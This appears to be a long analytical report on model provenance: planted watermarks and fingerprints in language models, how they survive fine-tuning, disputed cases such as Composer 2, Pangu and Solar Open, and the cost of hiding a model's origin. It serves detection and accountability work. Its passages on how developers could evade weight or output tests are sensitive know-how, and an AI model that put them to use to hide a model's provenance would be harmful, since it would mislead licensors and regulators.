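These marks did much worse in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025), where Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues planted 1,024 of them in three chat models. After fine-tuning, the researchers could detect the marks in only 1 of 18 combinations of model and training method. Their test was stricter, because it required at least 401 complete replies to match exactly, whereas Nasery and colleagues checked a single token. Chat formats may also have contributed. Russinovich and colleagues found that a system prompt asking for a particular style, such as talking like a pirate, could reduce the marks' success rate from 100% to below 10%. Training the marks in the model's chat format raised the rate to about 90%, but the model then followed system prompts less reliably.

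### A mark in what the model memorises

With EverTracer, the owner fine-tunes the model on 100 ordinary news texts instead of special answers, then checks whether a suspect model has memorised them. For each text, the owner makes several copies with 30% of the words replaced by similar ones. A model that has memorised the text should assign the original an unusually high probability compared with the altered copies. The owner also runs the comparison on a reference model trained on 1,000 other texts from the same source, and subtracts the result. On one fine-tuned Llama 2 model, this correction raised the share of planted texts that the test recognised from 12% to 79%.

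Xu and colleagues marked four models by planting texts from two news sources, then fine-tuned them with low-rank adapters on three datasets of 6,000 to 52,000 examples, for one or two passes. This gave 24 combinations of model, news source and dataset. In 18 of them, the test detected at least 72% of the planted texts while wrongly flagging 5% of unseen ones. In the other six, it detected 15% to 38%.

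Even 15% is useful evidence, because an unmarked model would reach 15 out of 100 only about once in 7,000 tries if the texts behave independently. Texts from one source caused a negligible loss of quality and texts from the other a more noticeable one, though adjusting the training could avoid the larger loss in one model. The test also needs token probabilities.

### A bias spread over many words

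A word-bias mark uses a secret key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens. The owner trains the model to favour the green ones, then counts them in its answers. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, the test statistic is

z = (g − 0.25) ÷ √(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ n),

where g is the share of green tokens and n is the number of tokens, ignoring a correction for repetition. Suppose fine-tuning has weakened the mark until only 26% of tokens are green. A single answer of 200 tokens gives z = 0.33, which proves nothing. But 100,000 tokens give z = 7.3, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹³.

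Gloaguen and colleagues presented a version of this mark at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026. Their model favours green tokens in only one domain, French in the main experiments. They fine-tuned three marked models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on general questions, mathematics or French conversations. Each run used about 16 million tokens, roughly as many as three passes through Alpaca. With 1,000 French prompts, they detected the mark in all 24 combinations, at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000. These prompts would cost about $0.20 at GPT-5 prices.

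Average benchmark scores barely changed, even on a French test, but an AI judge rated the marked models' French answers 1.4 to 2.1 points lower on a 10-point scale. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rating fell from 6.9 to 4.8. A weaker bias would cause less damage, but the owner would need more queries to detect it.

Other word-bias marks apply to everything a model writes and aim to identify individual short texts, so they can't combine evidence from 1,000 answers. They fade noticeably under fine-tuning. In *OpenStamp*, Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026) trained models with four such marks for 2,500 steps, about 60 million tokens of web text. All four marks weakened, though their own remained the easiest to detect. After the model was fine-tuned on Alpaca, their test recognised every news passage it wrote but only 70% of its answers to instructions.

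Results from other teams vary. *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification* (Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard, 2026) reports that 500 steps of fine-tuning reduced OpenStamp's detection rate to 29% on one model and 12% on another. *OpenMarkX* (2025) reports that the detection rate for its own mark fell from 54% after 300 steps on Alpaca to 17% after 1,500. By contrast, *MarkTune* (2025) reports substantial detection after 1,500 steps on web text.

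A test that detects the mark in only a small share of texts can still identify a marked model when many texts are available. For example, if a test flags 17% of a marked model's texts and 1% of other texts, an investigator would expect about 17 flags in 100 texts from a marked model, compared with about one in 100 other texts.

### Why memorised answers fade

A secret answer fades easily because the rest of the model depends on the arrangement of the network's units but not on that answer. New training text almost never contains the secret question, so if other updates weaken the answer, nothing strengthens it again. The answer also has to remain the most probable one, and a small change can make another answer more probable. A word bias, however, can lose most of its strength and still be detectable in enough text. None of these studies compared planted marks with weight fingerprints in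 the same model, so this explanation is partly an inference.

In Nasery and colleagues' experiments, the marks that fine-tuning erased were already weaker beforehand, and planting more marks made each one weaker on average. Fine-tuning on Alpaca erased more marks than fine-tuning on a mathematics dataset four times its size, probably because Alpaca's prompts are more like the secret prompts.

There is also evidence that memorised marks can last. Nasery and colleagues simulated later fine-tuning while planting 1,024 marks, and 99% survived the real fine-tuning. They also cite earlier work in which hidden behaviours survived further training when the trainers didn't know the trigger, although that work planted only two behaviours. *LexiMark* (2025) marks training data by substituting words. The method's AUC fell only from 0.97 to 0.94 after instruction tuning of a 410-million-parameter model.

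### How do these tests compare with continued pretraining?

The table compares the amount of further training with the 500 billion tokens Meta used for Code Llama 7B. The token counts are estimates, except for OpenStamp's.

| Mark | Further training | Tokens | Share of Code Llama's | Detection afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EverTracer | Alpaca, one pass | 5 million | 0.001% | 15–96% of planted texts |
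| Scalable marks | Alpaca, two passes | 10 million | 0.002% | 77% of 1,024 marks |
| Semantically conditioned watermark | Alpaca, three passes | 16 million | 0.003% | Every trial |
| OpenStamp | Web text, 2,500 steps | 60 million | 0.012% | Weaker, but better than three rivals |
| Chain & Hash | Alpaca and medical conversations, three passes each | 90 million | 0.018% | Two correct answers within 2–35 attempts |

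None of these tests comes close to the scale of continued pretraining. Nasery and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in training examples lowered the share of surviving marks by roughly the same amount. Going from 10 million tokens to 500 billion takes nearly five tenfold increases, too many to extrapolate confidently.

The nearest evidence at that scale concerns memorised text in general. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens, inserting chosen passages up to 256 times. In six further 1-billion-parameter models, they inserted the passages at different stages of training. The models could forget passages that stopped appearing, and they memorised a passage less well when the training text was larger. These results suggest that models could forget secret answers too, although an owner can train those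 far more intensively than a passage that appears a few times among billions of tokens.

Faint traces of memorization can last much longer than exact recall. The training-order test still detected them in OLMo after 2.3 trillion further tokens. A test like EverTracer's might therefore still work after continued pretraining if the owner planted many more than 100 texts. *Hubble* didn't test word-bias marks, so it is unclear how long those would last.

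### What planted marks can prove

Planted marks can be checked by querying the model, and they can identify the owner as well as the model. A fingerprint that needs no planting can show that two models are related, but both parties in a dispute can run the same test. With a planted mark, a match is also evidence of who made the original if the owner made a dated record of a secret key or a set of hashed questions before release. Planting also takes little compute. For Chain & Hash, it took between 8 minutes and 10 hours on eight A100s.

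An owner can also give each customer a differently marked copy and find out which copy leaked. Nasery and colleagues simulated 2,048 copies of a model and three customers who combined their copies to hide the marks. With about 500 marks per copy, the method almost always identified at least one of the three.

As with LLMPrint's prompts, an owner may be unable to reuse a secret question after revealing it, which is one reason to plant thousands of marks. Some researchers have designed training specifically to erase planted marks, but Xu and colleagues say nobody has systematically studied how well memorised text resists such training.

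Like other output tests, a test for a planted mark may not distinguish a model that inherited the marked model's weights from one distilled from its answers. Nasery and colleagues cite work showing that a word bias can pass to a student model trained on those answers. This transfer helps an owner who objects to distillation.

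## What have disputed models shown?

When a disputed model's origin has come to light, as with Composer 2, Miqu and Llama3-V, the first clue has usually been simple, such as a name left in a software request or copied code, and the developer has then admitted the origin. Two accusations based on weight statistics were less conclusive. The one against Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE remains unsettled. In the other, a chief executive accused Upstage of copying a Chinese model, but the executive's company later revised its own analysis.

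### Composer 2

Cursor (since renamed Grok Build) launched Composer 2 on 19 March 2026 as its own "frontier-level" programming model. The launch post credited the improvement to the company's first continued pretraining run. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) notes that the post did not name the model that the run started from. Cursor had not disclosed the first Composer's base model either. According to *The Base Model Controversy Behind Composer 2* (2026), when asked whether the first Composer was a fine-tune of an open model, Cursor's head of research replied that the company's focus was on reinforcement learning.

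The clue to Composer 2's origin came within hours. VentureBeat reports that a developer posting as Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a program that displayed each request, and saw one for a model called "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". The first part stands for Kimi K2.5 and "rl" for reinforcement learning. The rest looks like a date, a training step and a label for a faster version. Cursor had blocked this kind of inspection for Composer 1.5, and it quickly blocked it for Composer 2 as well.

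Nobody outside Cursor could test the weights, because the company has not released them. Moonshot's head of pretraining, Yulun Du, instead checked the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. VibecodedThis' *Cursor's Composer 2 Is Built on Kimi K2.5* quotes him as finding it "identical to our Kimi tokenizer" and concluding that Composer 2 was almost certainly a fine-tune. The match is weaker evidence than his conclusion suggests, because Moonshot publishes its tokenizer and another developer could use it for a model trained from random weights. Together with the name, though, the match made other explanations unlikely.

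Cursor confirmed the origin the same day. Its vice-president of developer education, Lee Robinson, said about a quarter of the total compute had gone into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training. Co-founder Aman Sanger said it was a mistake not to name Kimi in the launch post.

The dispute then turned to whether Cursor had permission to use Kimi K2.5. Two other Moonshot employees had posted that it did not, but they later deleted their posts, as did Du. On 20 March, Moonshot congratulated Cursor from its official account and described Cursor's use of the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI as "part of an authorized commercial partnership" (reproduced in Willison, 2026). Neither company has published the agreement, so outsiders can't tell whether it replaced the ordinary licence terms. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* names Kimi K2.5 as the base model, so Composer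 2's origin is no longer in question.

### What Cursor's compute shares count

Cursor disclosed the origin of Composer 2.5, released in May 2026. Its *Introducing Composer 2.5* states that the model uses the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint as Composer 2. The claim that 85% of the compute was Cursor's own comes from a chart caption on its product page, *Composer*, which says that this share "goes into additional training and RL". The chart has separate bars for Kimi K2, Kimi K2.5 and Cursor's training. Build Fast with AI reads the first two as 7.5% each.

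Cursor has not defined the shares further, but Moonshot's token counts help interpret them. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, then Kimi K2.5 on about 15 trillion more. The 6ND formula gives a total of 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, split almost evenly between the two stages, which fits the two equal bars. The chart therefore probably compares estimated FLOP and includes little of Moonshot's compute besides pretraining. If so, Cursor's share would be as follows:

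| | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's share of compute | About 25% | 15% |
| Extra-training ratio | 3 | 5.7 |
| Cursor's further training | 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| H100-hours at 40% utilisation | 12 million | 23 million |
| Rental at $2.74 an hour | $34 million | $64 million |

These figures are rough. Cursor used newer chips and a faster number format, which would lower the GPU time, while generating answers for reinforcement learning would raise it. If the shares measure GPU-hours instead of FLOP, Cursor did less arithmetic than the table suggests. It is also unclear whether the 85% includes failed runs, the creation of synthetic tasks or the training already done for Composer 2.

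Composer 2's ratio of 3 is about ten times that of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, but its weights didn't necessarily move further from its base. If Cursor had spent its whole share of the compute on continued pretraining, it would have needed more than 90 trillion tokens, three times as many as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5 in total. Most of the compute probably went into reinforcement learning, which changes weights far less. A weight test might therefore find Composer 2's origin easily, but running one requires access to the weights.

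### Miqu and Llama 2

In late January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called Miqu to Hugging Face without saying who had made it. Its answers resembled those of Mistral Medium, which Mistral then offered only as a paid service, but its layout matched that of Meta's Llama 2 70B.

Within days of Miqu's appearance, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote that a customer's employee had leaked an old Mistral model, which Mistral had retrained from Llama 2. The weight test of Zhu and colleagues later linked Miqu to Llama 2 as well. They already knew the answer, so the result served as a check on the test. It was a useful check because the leaked file was a quantised copy, and the test still detected the relation after the weights had been rounded.

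Mistral has not said how much further training Miqu had. Mensch wrote that its pretraining finished on the day Mistral 7B came out, ten weeks after Meta released Llama 2, so the run took at most ten weeks. He also said that the leaked copy had a watermark. It could help Mistral identify the customer who leaked the file, but outsiders could not have used it to learn that the model began as Llama 2.

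### Llama3-V and MiniCPM

In May 2024, three students, two of them at Stanford, released Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images. They said it cost under $500 to train and rivalled much larger commercial models.

Users soon noticed that Llama3-V's code and configuration files were nearly the same as those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open model from the Chinese company ModelBest and a research group at Tsinghua University. A configuration file lists the dimensions and settings that software needs to load a model's weights. Users also reported that Llama3-V's weights ran in MiniCPM's code after they changed some names. This proves only that the two models had the same layout, which a team could copy without copying any weights.

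A test of an unusual skill was more convincing. The MiniCPM developers had trained their model to read characters on bamboo strips more than 2,000 years old, using scans they had labelled themselves and never published. Llama3-V could also read the characters, and it made many of the same mistakes. The students could not have trained this skill into their model from public data. The private scans worked much like a planted mark, although the developers had not intended this.

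Two of the three authors apologised and withdrew the model. The matching code and weight layout make copying far more likely than imitation of MiniCPM's answers. Imitation could in principle explain the shared mistakes, but a team with $500 is unlikely to have collected answers about ancient bamboo strips.

### Pangu Pro MoE

Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture of experts with 72 billion parameters, on 30 June 2025. The company said it had trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend chips, and its technical report listed 13 trillion tokens of training text. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI published the paper by Yoon and colleagues, which argued that Huawei had upcycled Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Little is known about the group. According to zhangxinyue (2025), the unnamed author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica.

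The paper's main evidence is the layer-by-layer spread of the attention weights. The correlation between the two models was 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for the keys, 0.939 for the values and 0.973 for the output matrices. News reports repeated the average, 0.927. The layer-by-layer curves for the feed-forward blocks were also similar in both models.

Pangu's average score of 0.927 is high, but unrelated models can score that high too. Some pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9 in the same paper, and Chen and colleagues found scores of up to 0.956 between models from different organisations. The method also treats each layer as separate evidence, although neighbouring layers tend to have similar values, so 0.927 is less surprising than it would be if the layers were independent.

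The group later posted more comparisons. Pangu adds constants, called bias terms, to its queries, keys and values. Alibaba used these terms in every Qwen generation up to 2.5, but most other open models had dropped them. The spread of the biases followed nearly the same curve in both models, with a spike in the early layers. The curves were also similar for the normalisation weights and for the size of the models' internal values when they processed ordinary text.

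The bias terms show at most that Huawei borrowed part of Qwen's design. Close matches between individual bias values would be much better evidence of inherited weights, but Yoon and colleagues again compared only the spread of values in each layer. A shared design and a similar training recipe could also produce several of these resemblances at once, so counting each one as a separate coincidence overstates the evidence.

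Huawei's published code also contained the notice "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". This is good evidence that Huawei reused Alibaba's code, but weak evidence of where the weights came from, because a developer can use someone else's code to train a model from random weights.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", in a statement quoted by The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The lab acknowledged using open-source code and, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*, said it had properly licensed and marked all such parts. Using open-source code would explain the copyright notice but not the similar weight statistics.

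The accusers' original repository then disappeared, and somebody uploaded a copy. The copy also describes messages from people who claimed to work on Huawei's team. They said that the accusation was true and that a larger unreleased model, Pangu Ultra MoE, was very similar to DeepSeek-V3. Yoon and colleagues concede that they could not verify the senders' identities or the claim about the unreleased model. Other posts alleged that the developers had changed Pangu's vocabulary to hide its origin. Pangu's vocabulary does differ from Qwen's, but one would also expect a difference if Huawei had trained the model independently.

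Nobody has settled the dispute. *modelDNA*, written a year later, says it ran in the international press while no neutral party could reproduce the numbers. Yet Huawei released Pangu's weights, so a better test should be possible. One candidate is AWM, which detected every upcycled model in its benchmark. Huawei could also release early checkpoints, which would show whether training began from random weights.

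Until then, Pangu can't serve as evidence that fingerprints survive 13 trillion tokens of further training. Yoon and colleagues cite it as such evidence in their conclusion, where they give the figure as 15 trillion, but they also accuse Huawei of fabricating parts of its technical report. If Huawei did upcycle Qwen and misreport how it trained the model, its token count is unreliable too, and the fingerprint may have survived much less training than Yoon and colleagues claim.

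### Solar Open 100B

Upstage developed Solar Open 100B for a South Korean government programme to build national AI models. The rules required training from random weights. On 1 January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of another Korean company, Sionic AI, published an analysis suggesting that Upstage had instead fine-tuned GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. KoreaTechDesk reports that he found a cosine similarity of 96.8% between the two models' normalisation weights.

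These weights belong to a step that keeps the numbers inside the network at a manageable size. In each layer, the network rescales the internal vector and then multiplies each entry by a trained weight. The weights normally start at 1, and most stay positive. Lists of positive numbers near 1 all point in much the same direction, so their cosine similarity is always high. The table shows three made-up models with four weights each.

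| | Weights | Cosine similarity with A | Correlation with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.8, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Model B | 1.1, 0.9, 0.8, 1.2 | 0.976 | 0 |
| Model C | 1.2, 0.8, 1.1, 0.9 | 0.951 | −1 |

For A and B, the products of matching weights add up to 4.00, and each list's squares add up to 4.10, so the cosine similarity is 4.00 ÷ 4.10 = 0.976. Model C is high wherever A is low, yet its cosine similarity with A is still 0.951. Correlation removes this effect by first subtracting each list's average, which is 1 here. This leaves −0.2, 0.2, −0.1, 0.1 for A and 0.1, −0.1, −0.2, 0.2 for B. The products of these numbers add up to zero, so A and B are uncorrelated.

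In general, if two unrelated lists have the same average m and the same standard deviation s, their cosine similarity is about

m² ÷ (m² + s²).

Weights that vary by 18% around their average would therefore give 96.8%, the figure in the accusation, without any copying.

Sionic AI made the same correction in a revised analysis, *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*. The revision gives the original similarity as 0.99, not 96.8%, but the objection applies equally to both figures. It compares Solar and GLM with INTELLECT-3, a known fine-tune of GLM-4.5-Air, and with Phi-3.5-MoE, a separate Microsoft model with the same internal width.

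| Pair | Relation | Cosine similarity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | Derived | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Solar and GLM | Disputed | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Solar and Phi | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| GLM and Phi | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Solar and GLM were each more similar to Phi than to each other by the accuser's original measure. Layers in different positions also matched almost as closely as layers in the same position, with average cosine similarities of 0.940 and 0.950 respectively. One would expect corresponding layers to match clearly better than others in a fine-tuned model.

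Sionic AI also checked whether INTELLECT-3's developers had frozen the normalisation weights, since its near-perfect score would then not show how these weights respond to training. More than 90% of them had changed in the first three layers, and under 10% in the later ones, so training had altered them without disturbing the pattern.

The revised analysis removes the evidence for copying but doesn't prove independence, as Sionic AI acknowledges. The analysis compared less than 0.0002% of the model's weights. INTELLECT-3's developers used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so its score doesn't show what the correlation would be after trillions of tokens of continued pretraining. Comparing weights by position would also miss a derived model whose internal dimensions had been reordered.

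Upstage presented stronger evidence of its own at a public session in Seoul on 2 January, where its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, showed training logs, saved checkpoints and loss curves. The loss started high and fell gradually, as it does when training begins with random weights. A model with inherited weights would normally start with a much lower loss. Checkpoints are better evidence than a loss curve because an inspector can run each one and compare the earliest with the suspected base model.

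In its account of the session, KoreaTechDesk reports that only 0.0004% of Solar's parameters matched GLM's, leaving 99.9996% "statistically unique". But each layer has two sets of 4,096 normalisation weights, and over 47 layers these come to about 0.0004% of Solar's 102 billion parameters. The figure is therefore probably the share of the model that the accusation concerned, not the result of comparing the rest. Solar's benchmark results don't show whether it was copied either. *Solar Open Technical Report* reports that it beat GLM-4.5-Air by 19.5 percentage points on a Korean test of answer quality, but further training on Korean text could give a copied model the same advantage.

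The ministry in charge of the programme ordered an additional check before its mid-January evaluation, and Upstage advanced to the next stage. No public evidence now supports the claim that Solar came from GLM. A full weight comparison with a known false-positive rate would further strengthen the case for independence.

### A match found from outputs alone

Researchers have also begun to search for undisclosed origins by querying many commercial models. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) builds a fingerprint from how often a model gives each possible one-token answer, then measures the distance between fingerprints. Its most striking match is between Palmyra X5, which the US company Writer markets as its own model, and an open Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. The version of Palmyra X5 that the researchers queried was at a distance of 0.141 from the Qwen3 model, while the median distance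 between two samples of the same model was 0.140.

The paper presents this as a statistical finding about what the service returned, not as an accusation, and says there are benign explanations. For example, a service that passed some requests to another model could produce the same result even if the company had also trained its own model. The method also misses 7.3% of true matches and accepts 7.3% of false ones when the cut-off is set so that both error rates are equal. However, the Palmyra distance is well below the range for different models.

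The same search shows how training can hide a model's origin from an output test. Nvidia documents that Nemotron Super 49B derives from Llama 3.3, but the model's fingerprint was closer to Qwen models than to any version of Llama. The researchers attribute this to heavy training after pretraining. Cogito v2.1, another documented derivative, was still closest to its DeepSeek base. An output match can therefore be a good reason to investigate a model, but a model can be a derivative without producing one.

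### What revealed each origin

| Model | First clue | Other evidence | Developer's response | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miqu (2024) | Style of answers and layout | Weight test | Admission | Derived from Llama 2 |
| Llama3-V (2024) | Code and configuration | Same rare skill and mistakes | Apology and withdrawal | Derived from MiniCPM |
| Pangu Pro MoE (2025) | Spread of attention weights | Bias terms, copyright notice | Denial | Unsettled |
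| Solar Open 100B (2026) | Normalisation weights | Training logs and checkpoints | Denial, with records | Accuser's company revised its analysis |
| Composer 2 (2026) | Model name in a request | Tokenizer | Admission | Derived from Kimi K2.5 |

In the three settled cases, the developer's admission was the strongest evidence, and it came within days because the clues were easy to check. Anyone could read the name in Cursor's request or compare two code files. The statistics in the Pangu and Solar cases looked more scientific but were harder to interpret, because hardly anyone knew how unrelated models would score.

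Names and configuration files are also the easiest clues for a developer to remove. Cursor hid the model name again as soon as Fynn published it. A matching tokenizer, configuration or piece of code can point to a likely base model, but each can also match for innocent reasons. Only the weights provide direct evidence of whether one model inherited them from another, and outsiders never had Cursor's weights.

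These five cases are not a fair sample of models with undisclosed origins, because careful developers are less likely to attract an accusation. Some companies also disclose only part of a model's origin. Cognition, which owns the programming tool Windsurf, wrote that it had built its SWE-1.5 model on "a strong open-source model" without saying which. According to *The Base Model Controversy Behind Composer 2*, outsiders suspect it was Zhipu's GLM-4.6, but that is still an inference.

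## Is heavy fine-tuning a realistic way to hide a model's origin?

Heavy fine-tuning is an expensive way to hide the origin of a model whose weights are published, and no public case shows that it works. A developer who keeps the weights private avoids the strongest tests without any extra training. Cost alone doesn't rule out heavy fine-tuning, however, because some companies already spend more on further training than their base model cost, to get a better model.

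### The argument from cost

The argument that cost rules it out has three steps:

1. Further training hides a model's origin only if it is very long.
2. Training for that long costs nearly as much as training an equally good model from random weights.
3. A developer who can afford it therefore gains nothing by starting from someone else's model.

The extra-training ratio, r, makes this precise. If the base model took compute C to train, the further training takes rC. Suppose an equally good model trained from scratch would also take C. Starting from the base model then saves

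C − rC = (1 − r) × C,

which reaches zero at r = 1. The table applies this to Qwen2.5 7B, using the earlier estimates of 576,000 H100-hours for its pretraining and $2.74 an hour.

| r | Further tokens | Cost of further training | Saving over starting afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 1 trillion (as for Qwen2.5-Math) | $88,000 | $1.5 million |
| 0.31 | 5.5 trillion (as for Qwen2.5-Coder) | $480,000 | $1.1 million |
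| 0.5 | 9 trillion | $790,000 | $790,000 |
| 1 | 18 trillion | $1.6 million | None |
| 3 | 54 trillion | $4.7 million | A loss of $3.2 million |

This calculation assumes that the further training does nothing except hide the origin. If it also improves the model, a model trained from scratch would need some of the same training to keep up. Let u be the share of the further training that is useful in this sense. Matching the derived model from scratch then takes (1 + ur) × C, so the saving becomes

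(1 + ur) × C − rC = (1 − (1 − u) × r) × C.

If a fraction u of the further training is useful, the break-even point moves to r = 1 ÷ (1 − u). If half of it is useful, the developer breaks even at r = 2. If all of it is useful, starting from the base model saves C however long the training lasts.

In practice, the head start from the base model seems to disappear with enough further training. The finding cited in *OLMoE* puts the break-even point for upcycled models at about r = 1.2. But copying one block into every expert may waste some of what the base model learned, and nobody has measured the break-even point for a model that keeps its base model's architecture.

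### How much training would hiding take?

The best weight tests still detect the origin of the most heavily retrained models whose origin is known. These include Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and Llemma, with extra-training ratios of about a third, and the upcycled Qwen2-57B-A14B, with a ratio of about 1.2. Nobody has published a case in which ordinary further training defeated these tests, so the ratio at which they fail is unknown. For an ordinary dense model, it could be 0.5, 5, or so high that nobody would pay for the training.

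Zeng and colleagues used AWM to compare sixteen lightly trained derivatives of Llama 2 with their base models and found similarities of 96.6% to 99.99%. Further training that cost about half a million dollars lowered Qwen2.5-Coder's similarity to its base model to 38%, which is still far above that of any unrelated pair.

Alibaba, however, was not trying to hide anything. How far the weights move depends as much on the learning rate as on the amount of compute, so a developer who cared only about hiding a model's origin could probably move them further for the same money. Doing so would likely make the model worse, as the damaged Pythia derivatives and the small experiments in removing fingerprints suggest.

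Hiding a model's origin from an investigator who can only query it can take much less training. Nemotron Super 49B's answers looked closer to Qwen's than to those of its Llama base, even though Nvidia was not trying to hide its origin. The claim that hiding needs very long training is therefore well supported only for models with public weights.

### Is starting afresh the right comparison?

Many developers could not train an equally good model from scratch, so they care more about how good a model they can get for their budget than about the saving in the formula. Suppose a company has $500,000 for GPU time. At the same price and speed, it can train a 7.6-billion-parameter model on 5.7 trillion tokens. If it starts from Qwen2.5 7B instead of random weights, the finished model will have been trained on nearly 24 trillion tokens in total. The company would still be better off starting from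 Qwen even if it spent a good part of its budget on training only to hide the model's origin.

Data can be a bigger obstacle than compute. Alibaba has not released the 18 trillion tokens behind Qwen2.5, and another developer may be unable to collect as much good text at any price, as Upstage found with Korean. Starting from published weights gives a developer much of what the model learned from data that nobody else has. It is also less risky, because the base model's test results are already known and a new pretraining run can fail.

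Cursor, for example, had reasons besides GPU costs to build Composer 2 on an existing model, Kimi K2.5. Cursor's own training took about three times as much compute as training the base model, if its published shares measure compute, so it could apparently have paid for a pretraining run of that size. Starting from Kimi K2.5 let it avoid assembling some 30 trillion tokens of text and working out how to train on them.

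Composer 2 also shows that a ratio above 1 doesn't deter a company that expects a better product. If such a run also erased the model's origin, the company would have hidden it at no extra cost. But the origin may well survive, because most of Cursor's compute probably went into reinforcement learning, which changes weights very little. A developer who wanted both a better model and a hidden origin might have to pay for two different kinds of training.

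Whether hiding a model's origin is worthwhile also depends on what the developer would lose by disclosing it. Many developers would lose almost nothing, since the licence requires only a credit. The loss is much greater when the origin disqualifies the model. The South Korean programme that Upstage entered required training from random weights, so a place in it could be worth far more to a company than the GPU bill for hiding a base model.

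### Detection is cheap and can wait

AWM compares two models in under 30 seconds on one consumer graphics card. Even at the rental price of an H100, that would cost about 2 cents. Qwen2.5-Coder's further training took an estimated 176,000 hours on much faster chips, about 21 million times as long.

A wide search is affordable too. Comparing one suspect with 1.5 million public models would take 12,500 GPU-hours, or about $34,000 at the same price, plus the cost of downloading the files. An investigator could save most of that by checking only base models, because lightly trained derivatives stay close to them. The main difficulty is controlling false alarms without a p-value.

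Investigators also have more time. A developer has to finish hiding a model's origin before releasing the weights, but anyone who keeps a copy can run tests that researchers invent later. A developer who tested a model like Qwen2.5-Coder with HuRef in 2024 would have seen no match, but AWM would have found one a year later.

### Keeping the weights private

Training on trillions of extra tokens makes little sense as a way to evade weight tests, because a developer can keep outsiders from running any of them by offering the model only as a service. This takes no extra training and doesn't make the model worse. Investigators then have to rely on output tests, which are usually weaker, and the developer can weaken them further by withholding token probabilities.

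Private weights don't guarantee secrecy. A name in a software request revealed Composer 2's origin, and a customer's employee leaked Miqu. Former staff, hosting companies and training records can also reveal where a model came from, and a court or regulator might be able to demand access. By keeping the weights private, the developer also gives up the benefits of an open release, such as outside improvements and customers who want to run the model themselves.

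### Distillation into a new network

A developer who wants to publish weights could train a new network, starting from random weights, on the base model's answers. The student would inherit no weights, so a weight test should find no relation. (The test that matches gate and up weights is a possible exception, because it also responds to what units compute.)

Distillation still requires the compute of pretraining, because the student has to learn language from scratch. The teacher also has to generate the text, so if the two models are the same size, a run on generated text takes a third more compute than a run of the same length on existing text.

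Buying the text would cost far more. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, lists Moonshot's latest model, Kimi K3, at a usual price of $15 per million output tokens. At that rate, 18 trillion tokens would cost $270 million, about 170 times the GPU rental for training a 7.6-billion-parameter model on them. A student model may learn more per token from good answers than from average web text, but it would have to need far fewer tokens to make up the difference.

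Most developers who distil therefore start from an existing model and use a small set of answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a typical project. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. If the examples average 2,000 tokens, one training pass takes 6 to 7 H100-hours. The project cost little because Alibaba had already paid for the pretraining. The finished model's weights still descend from Qwen, so this kind of distillation adds a second origin without removing the first.

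According to the same article, distillation can transfer selected skills to a smaller, cheaper model, but it can't reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for advanced chips.

### How well can investigators detect distillation?

A student model often keeps some of its teacher's writing patterns. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) found in *Who Taught You That?* that students reproduce the sequences of parts of speech that their teachers tend to use, while word overlap is an unreliable way to identify the teacher. Jang and colleagues later built their test on similar patterns.

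Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare the suspect with an earlier version of itself. (One of the six researchers works at OpenAI, which has an interest in detecting distillation.) The investigator collects answers from several possible teachers and measures how well the suspect and the earlier version, the reference, predict each answer. The score is

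score = reference's loss − suspect's loss,

averaged over the tokens of the answer. The teacher whose answers have the highest scores is the most likely source.

The subtraction matters because some models write text that any model can predict easily. Suppose the reference's loss is 1.3 on teacher A's answers and 0.8 on teacher B's, while the suspect's losses are 0.9 and 0.7. The suspect's loss is lower than the reference's by 0.4 on A's answers and only 0.1 on B's, which points to A, even though the suspect's raw loss is lower on B's answers.

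To test this, Rawat and colleagues trained 24 students from four small models, using three teachers and two sets of prompts, and kept the 19 that improved. They also tested seven public models that their developers had trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. In the table, identification means picking the right teacher from a list that includes it, and detection means deciding whether any model on the list was the teacher.

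| Task | Models tested | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Identification among 4 candidates | 19 students | 100% |
| Identification when the teacher had followed an unusual prompt format | 4 students | 50%, or 75% with an adjustment |
| Identification among 10 candidates | 7 public models | 100% |
| Identification from R1's final answers, without its reasoning | 7 public models | 0% |
| Detection, with other students of the same teacher used to set the cut-off | 19 students | 83% |
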